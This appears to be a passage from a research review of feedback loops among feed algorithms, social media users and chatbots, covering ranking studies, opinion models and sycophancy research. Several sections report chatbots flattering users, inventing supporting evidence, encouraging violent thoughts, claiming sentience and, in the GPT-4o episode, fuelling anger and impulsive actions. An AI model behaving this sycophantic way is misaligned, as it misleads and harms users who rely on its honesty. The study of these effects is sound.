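More recent evidence shows that what people see affects what they write. Stalinski's *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* reports an experiment in which a browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Participants' own posts became less toxic. They also spent less time on these sites, saw fewer advertisements and switched to other social media that the extension didn't cover. In Facebook's earlier experiment with borderline nudity, reducing the unwanted content raised engagement, but a platform that reduces toxic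 posts may have to give up some engagement to improve what its users write.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family, over videos and articles that people consumed passively. The Wall Street Journal used internal documents to describe the consequences in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021). Facebook's point system gave a like one point, an emoji reaction or a simple reshare five, and a substantial comment 30.

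People write long comments when they are moved or interested, but also when they are angry. Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that divisive posts were doing best under the new system and that BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to make bad content. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from European political parties. One party in Poland estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative.

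Facebook's data scientists warned of unhealthy side effects on political content and news. In 2020 the company stopped boosting civic and health posts that its models predicted people would reshare widely. According to the documents, Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend this to other subjects if it would noticeably reduce meaningful social interactions. Facebook told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

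The documents are good evidence that publishers and parties believed the new ranking rewarded negative posts and that some adapted to it. They are weaker evidence of how much the change contributed, because the Polish party's figure is its own estimate and parties have an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their tone.

X has had a similar problem more recently. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) describes a study of 715 American users, whose feeds tended to amplify posts that conflicted with their values. Replies were less than 7% of interactions but carried much more weight than likes. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded that this was no longer true. He acknowledged that angry replies had caused people to see more such posts, but said X had since given much more weight to predicted replies to friends.

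### Do politicians follow the rewards?

Politicians are a useful test because many want attention and their posts are public. A 2023 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute stated that US politicians had learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. Later studies suggest that ranking is only part of the explanation.

Michael Kistner and colleagues examined messages by members of Congress from 2009 to 2022 (described in Petrova, *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*). Attacks on opponents got far more engagement than news of legislative achievements, and members' language became steadily more partisan on Twitter and Facebook. But it also became more partisan in their email newsletters, which no algorithm ranks. Members may have carried habits from social media into their emails, or the changes on all three channels may reflect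 a more divided Congress.

In *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026) analyzed the subjects of over 3.4 million tweets by candidates in the 2020 and 2022 elections. Tweets about divisive subjects such as guns and abortion got much more engagement than tweets about the economy or health care, which mattered more to voters. Yet candidates mostly wrote about the voters' priorities, and even those who gained most from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them.

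Part of the reason is that the gains shrink as a candidate posts more about divisive subjects. Ramaswamy and Bailey also suggest that candidates have to answer to voters. A video maker who earns a living from advertising doesn't have that constraint, so this result may not apply to other creators. But it shows that measuring what a ranking rewards isn't enough to predict what people will make.

### Why short tests miss changes in supply

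The political scientist Kevin Munger has argued that the feedback creators get from their audience is by far the largest effect of social media. No study described here directly compares this effect with the effects on viewers, and the usual experiments aren't designed to. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, points out that most research tests whether a ranked feed changes the person viewing it. Results for political attitudes have been mixed. Over time, however, people also learn from ranking what to post, which changes what is available for everyone to see.

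Testing a new ranking on a small share of viewers can't detect how authors would respond if the platform adopted it for everyone, because viewers in and out of the test choose from the same supply of posts. Suppose an angry post gets 1,000 comments and a calm one gets 500, and the new ranking would reduce the angry post's comments to 400. If the platform tests the ranking on 1% of viewers, the angry post still gets 994 comments, so its author has no reason to change. If the platform then adopts the ranking for everyone, the calm post gets more comments than the angry one, and authors may start to write differently.

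A harmful change could look safe for the same reason. In the first weeks of testing a system like Facebook's 2018 point system, nearly all the posts would come from people still writing for the old ranking.

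## Opinions in connected populations

People are influenced by one another as well as by their feeds. A reader who comes to favor a policy may argue for it with friends who never saw the same articles, and may follow new accounts that change what appears in the feed next. Models of a single user leave out both effects.

### Friends, first opinions and feeds

In *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Simone Mariano and Paolo Frasca extend Rossi's model of one reader to a whole network. Three forces pull on each person's opinion:

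rate of change = Σ friend's influence × (friend's opinion − own opinion) + anchor × (initial opinion − own opinion) + (recommended position − own opinion)

The anchor has the same role as *a* in Rossi's model. Another term links topics, so a recommendation about taxes could also change someone's view of public spending.

Suppose Ana and Ben are friends who both start at 0, which is neutral, and that the anchor and the friend's influence are both 1. The feed begins to show Ana content with a position of 0.9, while Ben's content stays neutral. Ana's opinion stops changing when it equals the average of Ben's opinion, her initial opinion and the recommended position. The same rule applies to Ben. Ana settles at 0.34 and Ben at 0.11, so he moves a third as far as she does even though his own feed hasn't changed.

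Without Ben, Ana would have settled at 0.45, so the friendship also limits how far her opinion shifts. If both feeds showed content at 0.9, both friends would reach 0.45. A researcher who changed only Ana's feed and compared her with Ben would find a difference of about 0.23, half the effect of changing both.

Studies reviewed by De Pasquale and colleagues found that a recommender can balance engagement and polarization better when it accounts for who influences whom than when it treats users separately.

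### Rewarding engagement and penalizing polarization

Mariano and Frasca treat recommendation as a control problem. The platform chooses which positions to show over an unlimited period, and tries to make a total cost as low as possible. Engagement lowers the cost, and several penalties raise it. For one user and one topic, the terms are:

- Engagement is the opinion multiplied by the recommended position. It is highest when both are extreme and on the same side.
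- Polarization is the square of the opinion. This penalizes distance from neutral, rather than disagreement between people.
- Deviation is the squared distance from the opinion that the user would hold without recommendations.
- Mismatch is the squared distance between the recommended position and the user's opinion.
- Effort is the square of the recommended position.

Each term has a weight. The problem is well behaved, with a best policy that keeps opinions stable, if the weights satisfy this condition:

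deviation + polarization + mismatch > (engagement + 2 × mismatch)² / (4 × (effort + mismatch))

Suppose the weights are 0.2 for deviation, 0.5 for polarization, 0.1 for mismatch and 1 for effort. The left side of the condition is then 0.8. With an engagement weight of 1, the right side is 1.2²/4.4 = 0.33 and the condition holds, but raising the engagement weight to 2 makes the right side 2.2²/4.4 = 1.1 and the condition fails. The condition stops holding at an engagement weight of about 1.68.

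To see where the condition comes from, consider a user who would be neutral without recommendations and whose current opinion is x. With an engagement weight of 1, the recommendation that minimizes the platform's cost at that moment is 0.55x, and the cost is 0.47x², which rises as the user becomes more extreme. With a weight of 2, the best recommendation is x itself and the cost is −0.3x², so the platform does better the more extreme the user is.

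When the condition fails, good behavior is no longer guaranteed, but opinions may still be stable because the platform also has to overcome the user's anchor. To hold an opinion at x when the anchor is a, the platform must keep recommending (1 + a)x, which is more extreme than the user's own opinion. With an engagement weight of 2, the platform's loss at each moment is (1.1a² − 0.3)x². If a is 1, the loss is 0.8x², and the platform's best policy is to let the opinion return to neutral. If a is 0.3, the loss is −0.2x², and the platform can always gain by pushing further, because opinions in this model have no upper limit. The loss changes sign when a is about 0.52.

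Mariano and Frasca give five examples of what can go wrong when the condition fails. In one, if the platform always recommends something more than twice as extreme as the user's current opinion, the rewards and penalties cancel exactly. That policy is optimal, and the user's opinions grow without limit. In another, ten users influence one another equally. Their differences on one topic stabilize while their average opinion keeps growing, so a platform that monitored only disagreement would miss the growth.

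The condition is a way to check a proposed objective before using it. It assumes that the platform knows everyone's opinions, anchors and influence on one another, and that people engage most with what they agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that people also engage with content that offends or enrages them.

### Individuals can move while the population stays the same

Even a population whose opinions look stable may contain many people who have changed their minds. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, studied a large group of users who follow Rossi's update rule and don't influence one another. Recommendations can take any position. In the simplest case, the recommender shows each user a random item and then repeats it forever. The user's opinion settles at:

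h × initial opinion + (1 − h) × recommended position, where h = a/(a + c)

Here h is the share of the final opinion that comes from the initial one. In the example from Rossi's model, it was 0.5.

Now suppose that initial opinions and recommended positions both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of final opinions is √(h² + (1 − h)²), and the typical distance that a person moves (the root mean square) is √2 × (1 − h).

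| Share from initial opinion, h | Spread of opinions afterwards | Typical individual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 |

In the last row, everyone has adopted the position of a random item. Half of the population has changed sides, but equal numbers have moved in each direction, so the overall distribution is unchanged. Researchers who polled different people each year would therefore miss this large change, but they would find it if they surveyed the same people each time.

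This contrast depends on weak anchors and on a catalog that mirrors the population. When h is 0.5, the narrower spread would show up in an ordinary poll. A catalog that leaned to one side would shift the average opinion.

More exploration can reverse the pattern. If the recommender picks a new random item at every step, and the weights are a = 0, b = 0.7 and c = 0.3, each person's opinion becomes an average of many items. The spread falls to 0.42, a change that a poll would easily detect, even though the typical individual change is smaller, at 1.08. Lanzetti and colleagues found a similar contrast in simulations with weak anchors, where the settings that moved individuals the most were often those that changed the population the least.

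### Influence through other people's likes

Users who aren't friends can still affect one another through the recommender. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics*, simulated 500 people watching an endless stream of videos. Each video had one of 21 positions between −1 and 1. People could like a video, dislike it or do neither, and the longer they watched a video, the more it changed their opinion. The recommender gave equal weight to each person's own history and to what everyone had recently liked.

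The feed's effect depended on people's initial opinions. When most people began near neutral, the feed made opinions more extreme and spread them further apart, especially when it strongly favored the highest-scoring videos, in which case the spread rose by about 34%. When the population began in two opposing camps, the same feed brought opinions closer together. One interpretation is that the feed pulls opinions towards its own typical spread, whether they begin closer together or further apart.

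In one run that began near neutral, a video with a position of 0.1 went viral after about 800 of the 1,000 steps. The recommender then showed it to everyone, and opinions gathered between 0.1 and 0.2. Davidson and Ye conclude that viral content can reduce polarization. But this video was almost neutral, and a more extreme one might also make opinions converge, but around a more extreme position.

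The model assumes that people with stronger opinions watch agreeable videos for longer, which rewards the recommender for favoring extreme positions. If moderate people watched for just as long, the effect on a neutral population might be weaker.

### Suggestions of whom to follow

In all these models, the connections between people are fixed or absent. Real platforms suggest new people to follow, and a ranked feed can also introduce users to unfamiliar accounts. An experiment on X, described in a later section, found lasting changes in whom people follow.

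Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, modeled suggestions of new connections based on two common criteria, similar opinions and mutual friends. At each step, every user accepts one suggestion and drops an existing connection at random. Users' current connections then influence their opinions. If the connections were fixed or changed at random, a connected population would reach agreement, so any lasting division comes from the suggestions.

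The model has a strength setting for how much similarity affects who is suggested. At a strength of 1, a person whose opinion is half as far away is about twice as likely to be suggested, and at a strength of 2, about four times as likely. Suggestions based on opinion began to polarize the population at a strength of about 1. Suggestions based on mutual friends did so only at higher strengths, and they produced less polarization. But they broke the network into more separate pieces, with opinions leaning towards one side overall.

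Suggestions based on both similar opinions and mutual friends worked better than those based on opinion alone. When suggestions strongly favored similar opinions, giving a little weight to mutual friends kept the network connected and let moderate opinions survive.

A second model seems to give the opposite result. In *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026) simulated 100 people who each held one of two opinions and sometimes copied a neighbor's opinion or replaced a connection. When people could connect with anyone who shared their opinion, frequent replacement split the network into two large camps. When they could connect only with like-minded friends of friends, the network broke into many small echo chambers and some people lost all their connections. In networks that began with tight local clusters, the most common echo chamber size was only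 about 8% of the population.

The two results are compatible because the models use different rules for suggesting connections. In the model by Veider and colleagues, a friend of a friend is suggested only if they share the user's opinion. Dantas Franco and colleagues let people with mutual friends connect even if they disagree, and always leave some chance of a connection to a stranger. The effect of a "people you may know" list may therefore depend on whether it also filters for similar views.

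### A platform populated by language models

The models described so far represent people with a few equations. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) instead used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to simulate 500 users with profiles based on an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, these users could write posts about the news, repost what they saw and follow one another.

Three familiar problems appeared. About 92% of follows stayed within the same political group. The top 10% of users had at least three-quarters of all followers. More partisan users also tended to have slightly more followers and reposts, but the correlations were about 0.1 and almost disappeared in one of five runs.

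Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. Their basic platform doesn't fully support this, because half of each timeline consisted of widely reposted posts from strangers, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. The version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order is a better test. Political sorting was no weaker in that version, and the link between partisanship and influence was stronger. But attention was much more evenly shared, and the most-followed user had 56 followers on average, down from 203. In this simulation, engagement ranking caused much of the inequality but wasn't needed for the political sorting.

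Other changes helped less. Showing more posts from political opponents had little effect. Favoring posts that showed empathy and reasoning reduced follows within the same group to about 87% and weakened the advantage of partisan users, but it also made attention slightly more concentrated.

### Can language models stand in for people?

The political sorting is also the result most likely to come from the language model itself. *LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily* (2024) found that social networks generated by language models exaggerate how much people connect with others who share their politics. Interests generated by the model carried the same political stereotypes, and Larooij and Törnberg also used a language model to generate their users' hobbies. But hiding the users' biographies barely reduced the sorting, so the simulated users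 may have recognized political allies from their posts.

Small choices of wording can also change a simulation's results. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 social media users with fixed opinions, and described the same users either in bullet points or in prose. They measured how far users interacted with people who shared their views, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (complete separation). Changing the format shifted the result by 0.194 with GPT-5.2 but by only 0.002 with Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had found that starting GPT-5.2 users in a more like-minded network raised the same measure by 0.145. The format of a description could therefore affect the result more than a real difference between two societies.

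Larooij and Törnberg repeated their basic simulation with two other language models and found the same general patterns. This makes it less likely that the results are a quirk of GPT-4o-mini, but the models could share a bias. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) notes that language models readily reproduce echo chambers but have difficulty reproducing toxic behavior and the variety of what people write. This is a serious limitation for a study of angry posts.

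*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a "validation crisis" in which researchers often check only whether simulated behavior looks plausible. One exception is *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which tested ways to increase engagement with verified news on 13,835 simulated users. Adding more news had an effect in the same direction as in a comparable study of real people. Moving news higher in the feed had the largest effect, but the researchers did not check that result against human data.

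### Where the predictions differ

Several of these disagreements could be settled with data that platforms have or could collect.

| Question | Predictions | Useful data |
|---|---|---|
| Does personalization push moderate people apart? | Davidson and Ye: yes, but it brings opposing camps closer. Lanzetti and colleagues: the spread can shrink or stay the same while individuals move. | Repeated surveys of the same people, with feeds assigned at random |
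| Do friend-of-a-friend suggestions break up a network? | Veider and colleagues: yes, into many small groups. Dantas Franco and colleagues: a little weight on mutual friends can hold it together. | Records of suggestions shown and accepted, and of how the network changed |
| Would a chronological feed reduce political sorting? | Larooij and Törnberg: no. In the two models of follow suggestions, sorting depends on how the platform chooses them. | Separate random tests of post ranking and follow suggestions |

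Random assignment matters when measuring the effects of both feeds and friend suggestions. People who give an extreme answer in one survey tend to give a milder one in the next, whatever they have read in between, so a feed could appear to moderate them even if it had no effect. Friends may agree because they influenced each other, because they chose each other or because the platform introduced them, and these causes can't be separated using a single snapshot of the network. If a platform randomly varied friend suggestions between groups of users and left the ranking of posts alone, later differences between the groups' networks would show the effect of the suggestions.

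## Chatbots that learn from the people they influence

Unlike a feed, which chooses among posts that other people have written, a chatbot writes a new answer to whatever the user has just said, so it can respond to an opinion within seconds. Users can also influence chatbots' later answers more slowly, through stored notes on earlier conversations, training on users' ratings, and generated text that ends up in the data for a later model. Much of the research on these loops concerns sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and support their views whether or not they are right.

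### How a small bias grows

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people that tested whether a bias grows as it passes from people to an AI system and back. Fifty people first saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these 5,000 answers chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

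Another 50 people then did the task, and saw the classifier's answer each time after giving their own. They had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they started seeing its answers. Once they did, they averaged 56.3%, and reached 61.4% in the last of six blocks. They judged each set of faces before seeing the classifier's answer to it, so they had learned its bias and weren't just copying it.

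The classifier enlarged the bias because people's answers were noisy. If the faces gave it no useful information, it would match the most answers, 53%, by always outputting "more sad". It did this when the researchers trained it on random answers with the same slight bias. When they trained it on correct answers with that bias, it didn't enlarge the bias.

Replacing the classifier with people stopped the growth in bias. Participants changed their answer in 11% of disagreements with another person, compared with 33% of disagreements with the classifier. Those who believed that the classifier was a person still picked up its bias, but less of it, so what participants believed about the source mattered as well as the answers it gave.

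In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 percentage points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were equally large.

Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing some of these pictures, participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

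These experiments tested parts of the feedback loop but not the full loop, because nobody retrained the classifier on the people it had influenced. By the last block, those people's bias was 11 points, nearly four times the 3 points in the original data. A retrained classifier would therefore have started from a larger bias, but that bias couldn't grow indefinitely, because people can answer "more sad" at most 100% of the time. The experiments also didn't measure how long the bias lasted once people stopped using the system.

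### Within one conversation

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who reasons perfectly from evidence but assumes the chatbot is impartial. The user starts out 50% sure of a true claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round, the user voices either the claim or its opposite, with a probability that matches their current belief. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one gives whatever evidence best supports the opinion the user just voiced, inventing it if necessary.

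Each piece of evidence multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5. A user who hears 12 more pieces for the false side than for the true side becomes over 99% sure of the falsehood. This happens in fewer than 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot and in half of those with one that is always sycophantic. The sycophantic chatbot only supports whichever opinion the user currently expresses, without aiming to persuade anyone.

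Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth helps but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it always picks the true piece of evidence that best supports the view the user voices. The chance that at least one of the two pieces supports that view is 64% (1 − 0.6²) if the view is false and 84% if it is true. The pull towards the truth and the pull away from it balance when the user gives the truth a 29% chance. The conversation tends to move the user towards the truth if they start above that level and further from it if they start below. As with Rossi's news reader, chance events early on can decide which view a person ends up with.

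Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic. These users were much safer, but not immune. A moderately sycophantic chatbot misled them more often than an extreme one, because they could detect constant agreement. They also found it harder to detect a chatbot that carefully selected true facts than one that invented them. The simulation shows that a spiral doesn't require irrational users, but it can't show how often one occurs. The simulated users have no friends, doctors or newspapers to consult, and the researchers chose the numbers for illustration.

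Experiments show that sycophancy affects people's judgment. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), when an AI system chose information to fit participants' hypotheses, they became more confident in those hypotheses but got no closer to the truth.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version felt about 25% more "in the right" than those given a less agreeable one, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

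In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) seem to have found the opposite. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much of it to share, and asked which way they were leaning before some of them consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, compared with no chat. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot weakened this effect, but people still ended up no further apart than without a chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to push choices apart.

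The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a franker one, which isolates the effect of sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot, so their result also reflects the effect of the useful information it gave. A sycophantic chatbot can be worse than a frank one and still better than none. The subject may matter too, since a chatbot gets only one side of a personal quarrel.

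### Reports of delusional spirals

Long conversations with a chatbot have reportedly left some people certain of outlandish beliefs. Chandra and colleagues describe an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy, but his delusions kept growing. The Human Line Project, a support organization, had documented almost 300 cases by the time of their paper, and press reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

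In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. They used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. Conversations tended to last much longer after a message expressing romantic interest, but such messages could be a result of heavy use as well as a cause.

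These figures describe severe cases, not typical users. The participants volunteered, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions. They also had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. OpenAI has published estimates of mental health problems among its users, but such estimates include people whose problems began before they used a chatbot. The share of users who have had a spiral caused by a chatbot remains unknown.

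### What the user and the chatbot remember

A chatbot's effects on a user can carry over into new conversations, even when the chatbot itself starts afresh. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Most of them discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest used none. By the end, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family, though they spent no less time with other people.

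The group using the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, even though the software erased the chat history after each conversation. Only the users' own memories could carry the effect forward. If the chatbot also keeps a record, a user's belief that it supported on Monday can shape its answers on Friday, before the user mentions it again.

One person in Moore and colleagues' study created such a memory by hand, asking the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality and then pasting it into one conversation after another. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that stored memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, but reports no evidence that it does so broadly. A clearer answer would require an experiment that randomly turned memory on for some users and off for others.

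### Training on ratings: GPT-4o in April 2025

Developers often train chatbots with several reward signals, and a small change in how those signals are weighted can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for its predicted chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up score has 30% of the weight, the candid answer gets the higher reward, 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68.

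OpenAI had a problem of this kind with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. In an update released on April 24 and 25, 2025, the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

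The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

The update scored well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. It has since promised to add such tests and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when user comparisons look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before release.

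In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its earlier account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that this might not be enough. For three weeks, people kept rating the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful and understanding than the neutral one, while their satisfaction with other people was lower. A developer that asked only about satisfaction with the chatbot would have concluded that the sycophantic one was working well.

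Users may want some validation, but their preferences don't push chatbots towards unlimited flattery. When 500 people tried all three of Ibrahim's chatbots, 55% chose the sycophantic one. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The first replies of 54 other models also showed no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

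In the GPT-4o episode, ratings changed the chatbot, which is half of the feedback loop. The episode lasted only days, too short to show whether the chatbot then changed how people rated later answers. So far, the evidence that repeated training on approval teaches a chatbot to manipulate people comes mainly from experiments with simulated users.

### Generated text as training data

In the slowest loop, some of the text that chatbots produce ends up online, where developers may collect it to train the next model. Training on text that other models generated can reduce a model's performance, a decline known as model collapse.

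Chance is one cause. Suppose 10% of 1,000 documents express a minority view, and a model trained on them writes 1,000 new ones. It might produce 90 or 110 with that view instead of 100. If the developer throws away the old documents, the next model starts from the new figure, and the errors accumulate. After enough rounds, the view either disappears or appears in every document, and a view that has disappeared can't return.

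The usual reply is that developers can keep the original data. If they keep every document and add each new batch, later batches make up a shrinking share of the total. In this example, the typical drift then stays below 0.8 percentage points, however many rounds there are.

Keeping old data is less effective against a consistent bias. Suppose the minority view appears 90% as often in each model's output as in its training data. Ignoring chance, the view's share of the training data would change as follows.

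| Training data for each new model | Share after 10 rounds | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest generated text | 3.5% | 0% |
| Original data plus all generated text so far | 8.1% | Falls very slowly towards 0% |
| Half original data, half latest generated text | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Reserving a fixed share for the original data works best here, because it anchors the model much as initial beliefs do the reader in Rossi's model. But the original data only show what people wrote in the past. If chatbots change what people think, new text written by humans will reflect that influence too.

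### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this feedback loop could entrench a population's existing beliefs, including false ones, until alternatives almost vanish. In the paper's model, people estimate an unknown number from their own noisy measurements. They tell a chatbot their estimates and how confident they are, and the chatbot combines these into an answer that it reports back. Everyone treats this answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own estimates. They become more confident and report that confidence to the chatbot, so the same evidence is counted again.

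The outcome depends on a loop gain:

number of users × chatbot's trust in each user × each user's trust in the chatbot

A trust of 1 means giving someone else's stated evidence full weight, and 0.1 means giving it a tenth. People eventually find the right answer if the product is 1 or less, but become certain of a wrong one if it is above 1. With 100 users and a trust of 0.1 in each direction, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If the chatbot's trust in each user rose to 0.2, every trip round the loop would double the weight of old evidence. After ten trips, the earliest measurements would have 1,024 times their original weight, and new ones would arrive too slowly to correct their errors.

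Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but acknowledge that trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows. If the chatbot gave 100 users together only as much weight as one person, the product would equal each user's trust in the chatbot, and lock-in would require people to trust the chatbot more than they trust themselves. Fact-checking also works against lock-in, as does any knowledge models gain from sources other than people's opinions.

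The team simulated the process with 100 language-model agents that repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarized their own views. On all four topics, opinions gathered near one extreme. This is weak evidence about human users, because Hashemi and colleagues found that language models herd more readily than people.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of lock-in in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. The trend in variety turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. But over the whole year, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were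 statistically significant.

Even a clear drop wouldn't prove that the loop caused it. A new version may attract different tasks or respond in a different style, whatever data it was trained on. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

### A threshold for spreading errors

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, add conversation between people. Errors spread through a social network, AI systems retrain on society's average error, and their output adds to what people hear. The errors die away if:

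share surviving checks × [(1 − AI share) × social amplification + AI share × unfiltered share] < 1

The AI share is the share of people's information that comes from AI. Social amplification is the factor by which errors grow as people pass them on, and the unfiltered share is the part of AI error that regulators or developers don't remove. Errors fade only if each round of talking, checking and retraining leaves less error than there was before. Clusters of like-minded people don't change this threshold, but they make errors fade more slowly.

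Bos and Bosi conclude that greater use of AI requires stricter filtering in a society where errors would die away without AI. Their own condition doesn't support this, because its left side is always below 1 in such a society, even with no filtering. Filtering matters only where errors would grow without AI, and there the model gives the opposite result. Suppose that 80% of errors survive checks and that social amplification is 1.5.

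| AI share of information | Left side without filtering | AI error to filter out |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.12 | At least 75% |
| 30% | 1.08 | At least 33% |
| 60% | 0.96 | None |

More AI helps in this model because it replaces gossip, which enlarges errors, with a system that only averages them. But Glickman and Sharot's classifier enlarged a bias from 3 points to 15. If AI systems enlarged society's errors fivefold too, the last term in the brackets would be five times as large. With 80% of errors surviving checks, no social amplification (a factor of 1) and an AI share of 30%, the left side would rise from 0.8 to 1.76. Greater use of AI could then make a stable society unstable. The amount of filtering needed therefore depends on whether retraining enlarges errors, and the model assumes it doesn't.

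### Where the comparison with feeds fails

A chatbot can always write another argument for an unusual belief, whereas a recommender can run out of posts that support it. A chatbot can also answer the user's specific doubts, which makes it better than a recommender at both correcting mistakes and defending them. Other people can object to a post in public, but they usually don't see a private chat.

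Unlike a feed's click log, a chatbot transcript often contains the user's reasons. But reweighting the records by how likely each item was to appear, which can work for a feed, would be very unreliable for a chatbot because the probability of any exact long answer is tiny.

Qiu and colleagues also note that recommenders adapt to each user, while developers have mostly trained chatbots on everyone's combined preferences. A feed might therefore push groups apart where a chatbot would draw them towards one shared view. Memory and personal settings make chatbots more like feeds. In Qiu's model, this personalization wouldn't prevent lock-in, because even a single user and a chatbot can lock in a false belief if they trust each other too much.

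## What experiments on real feeds have found

Researchers usually study one link of a real platform's feedback loop at a time: how ranking affects what people see, how what they see affects their attitudes, or how their behavior affects ranking. The most reliable tests randomly assign people to different feeds. Audits record what a platform shows without changing it, so they mostly test the first link.

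### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

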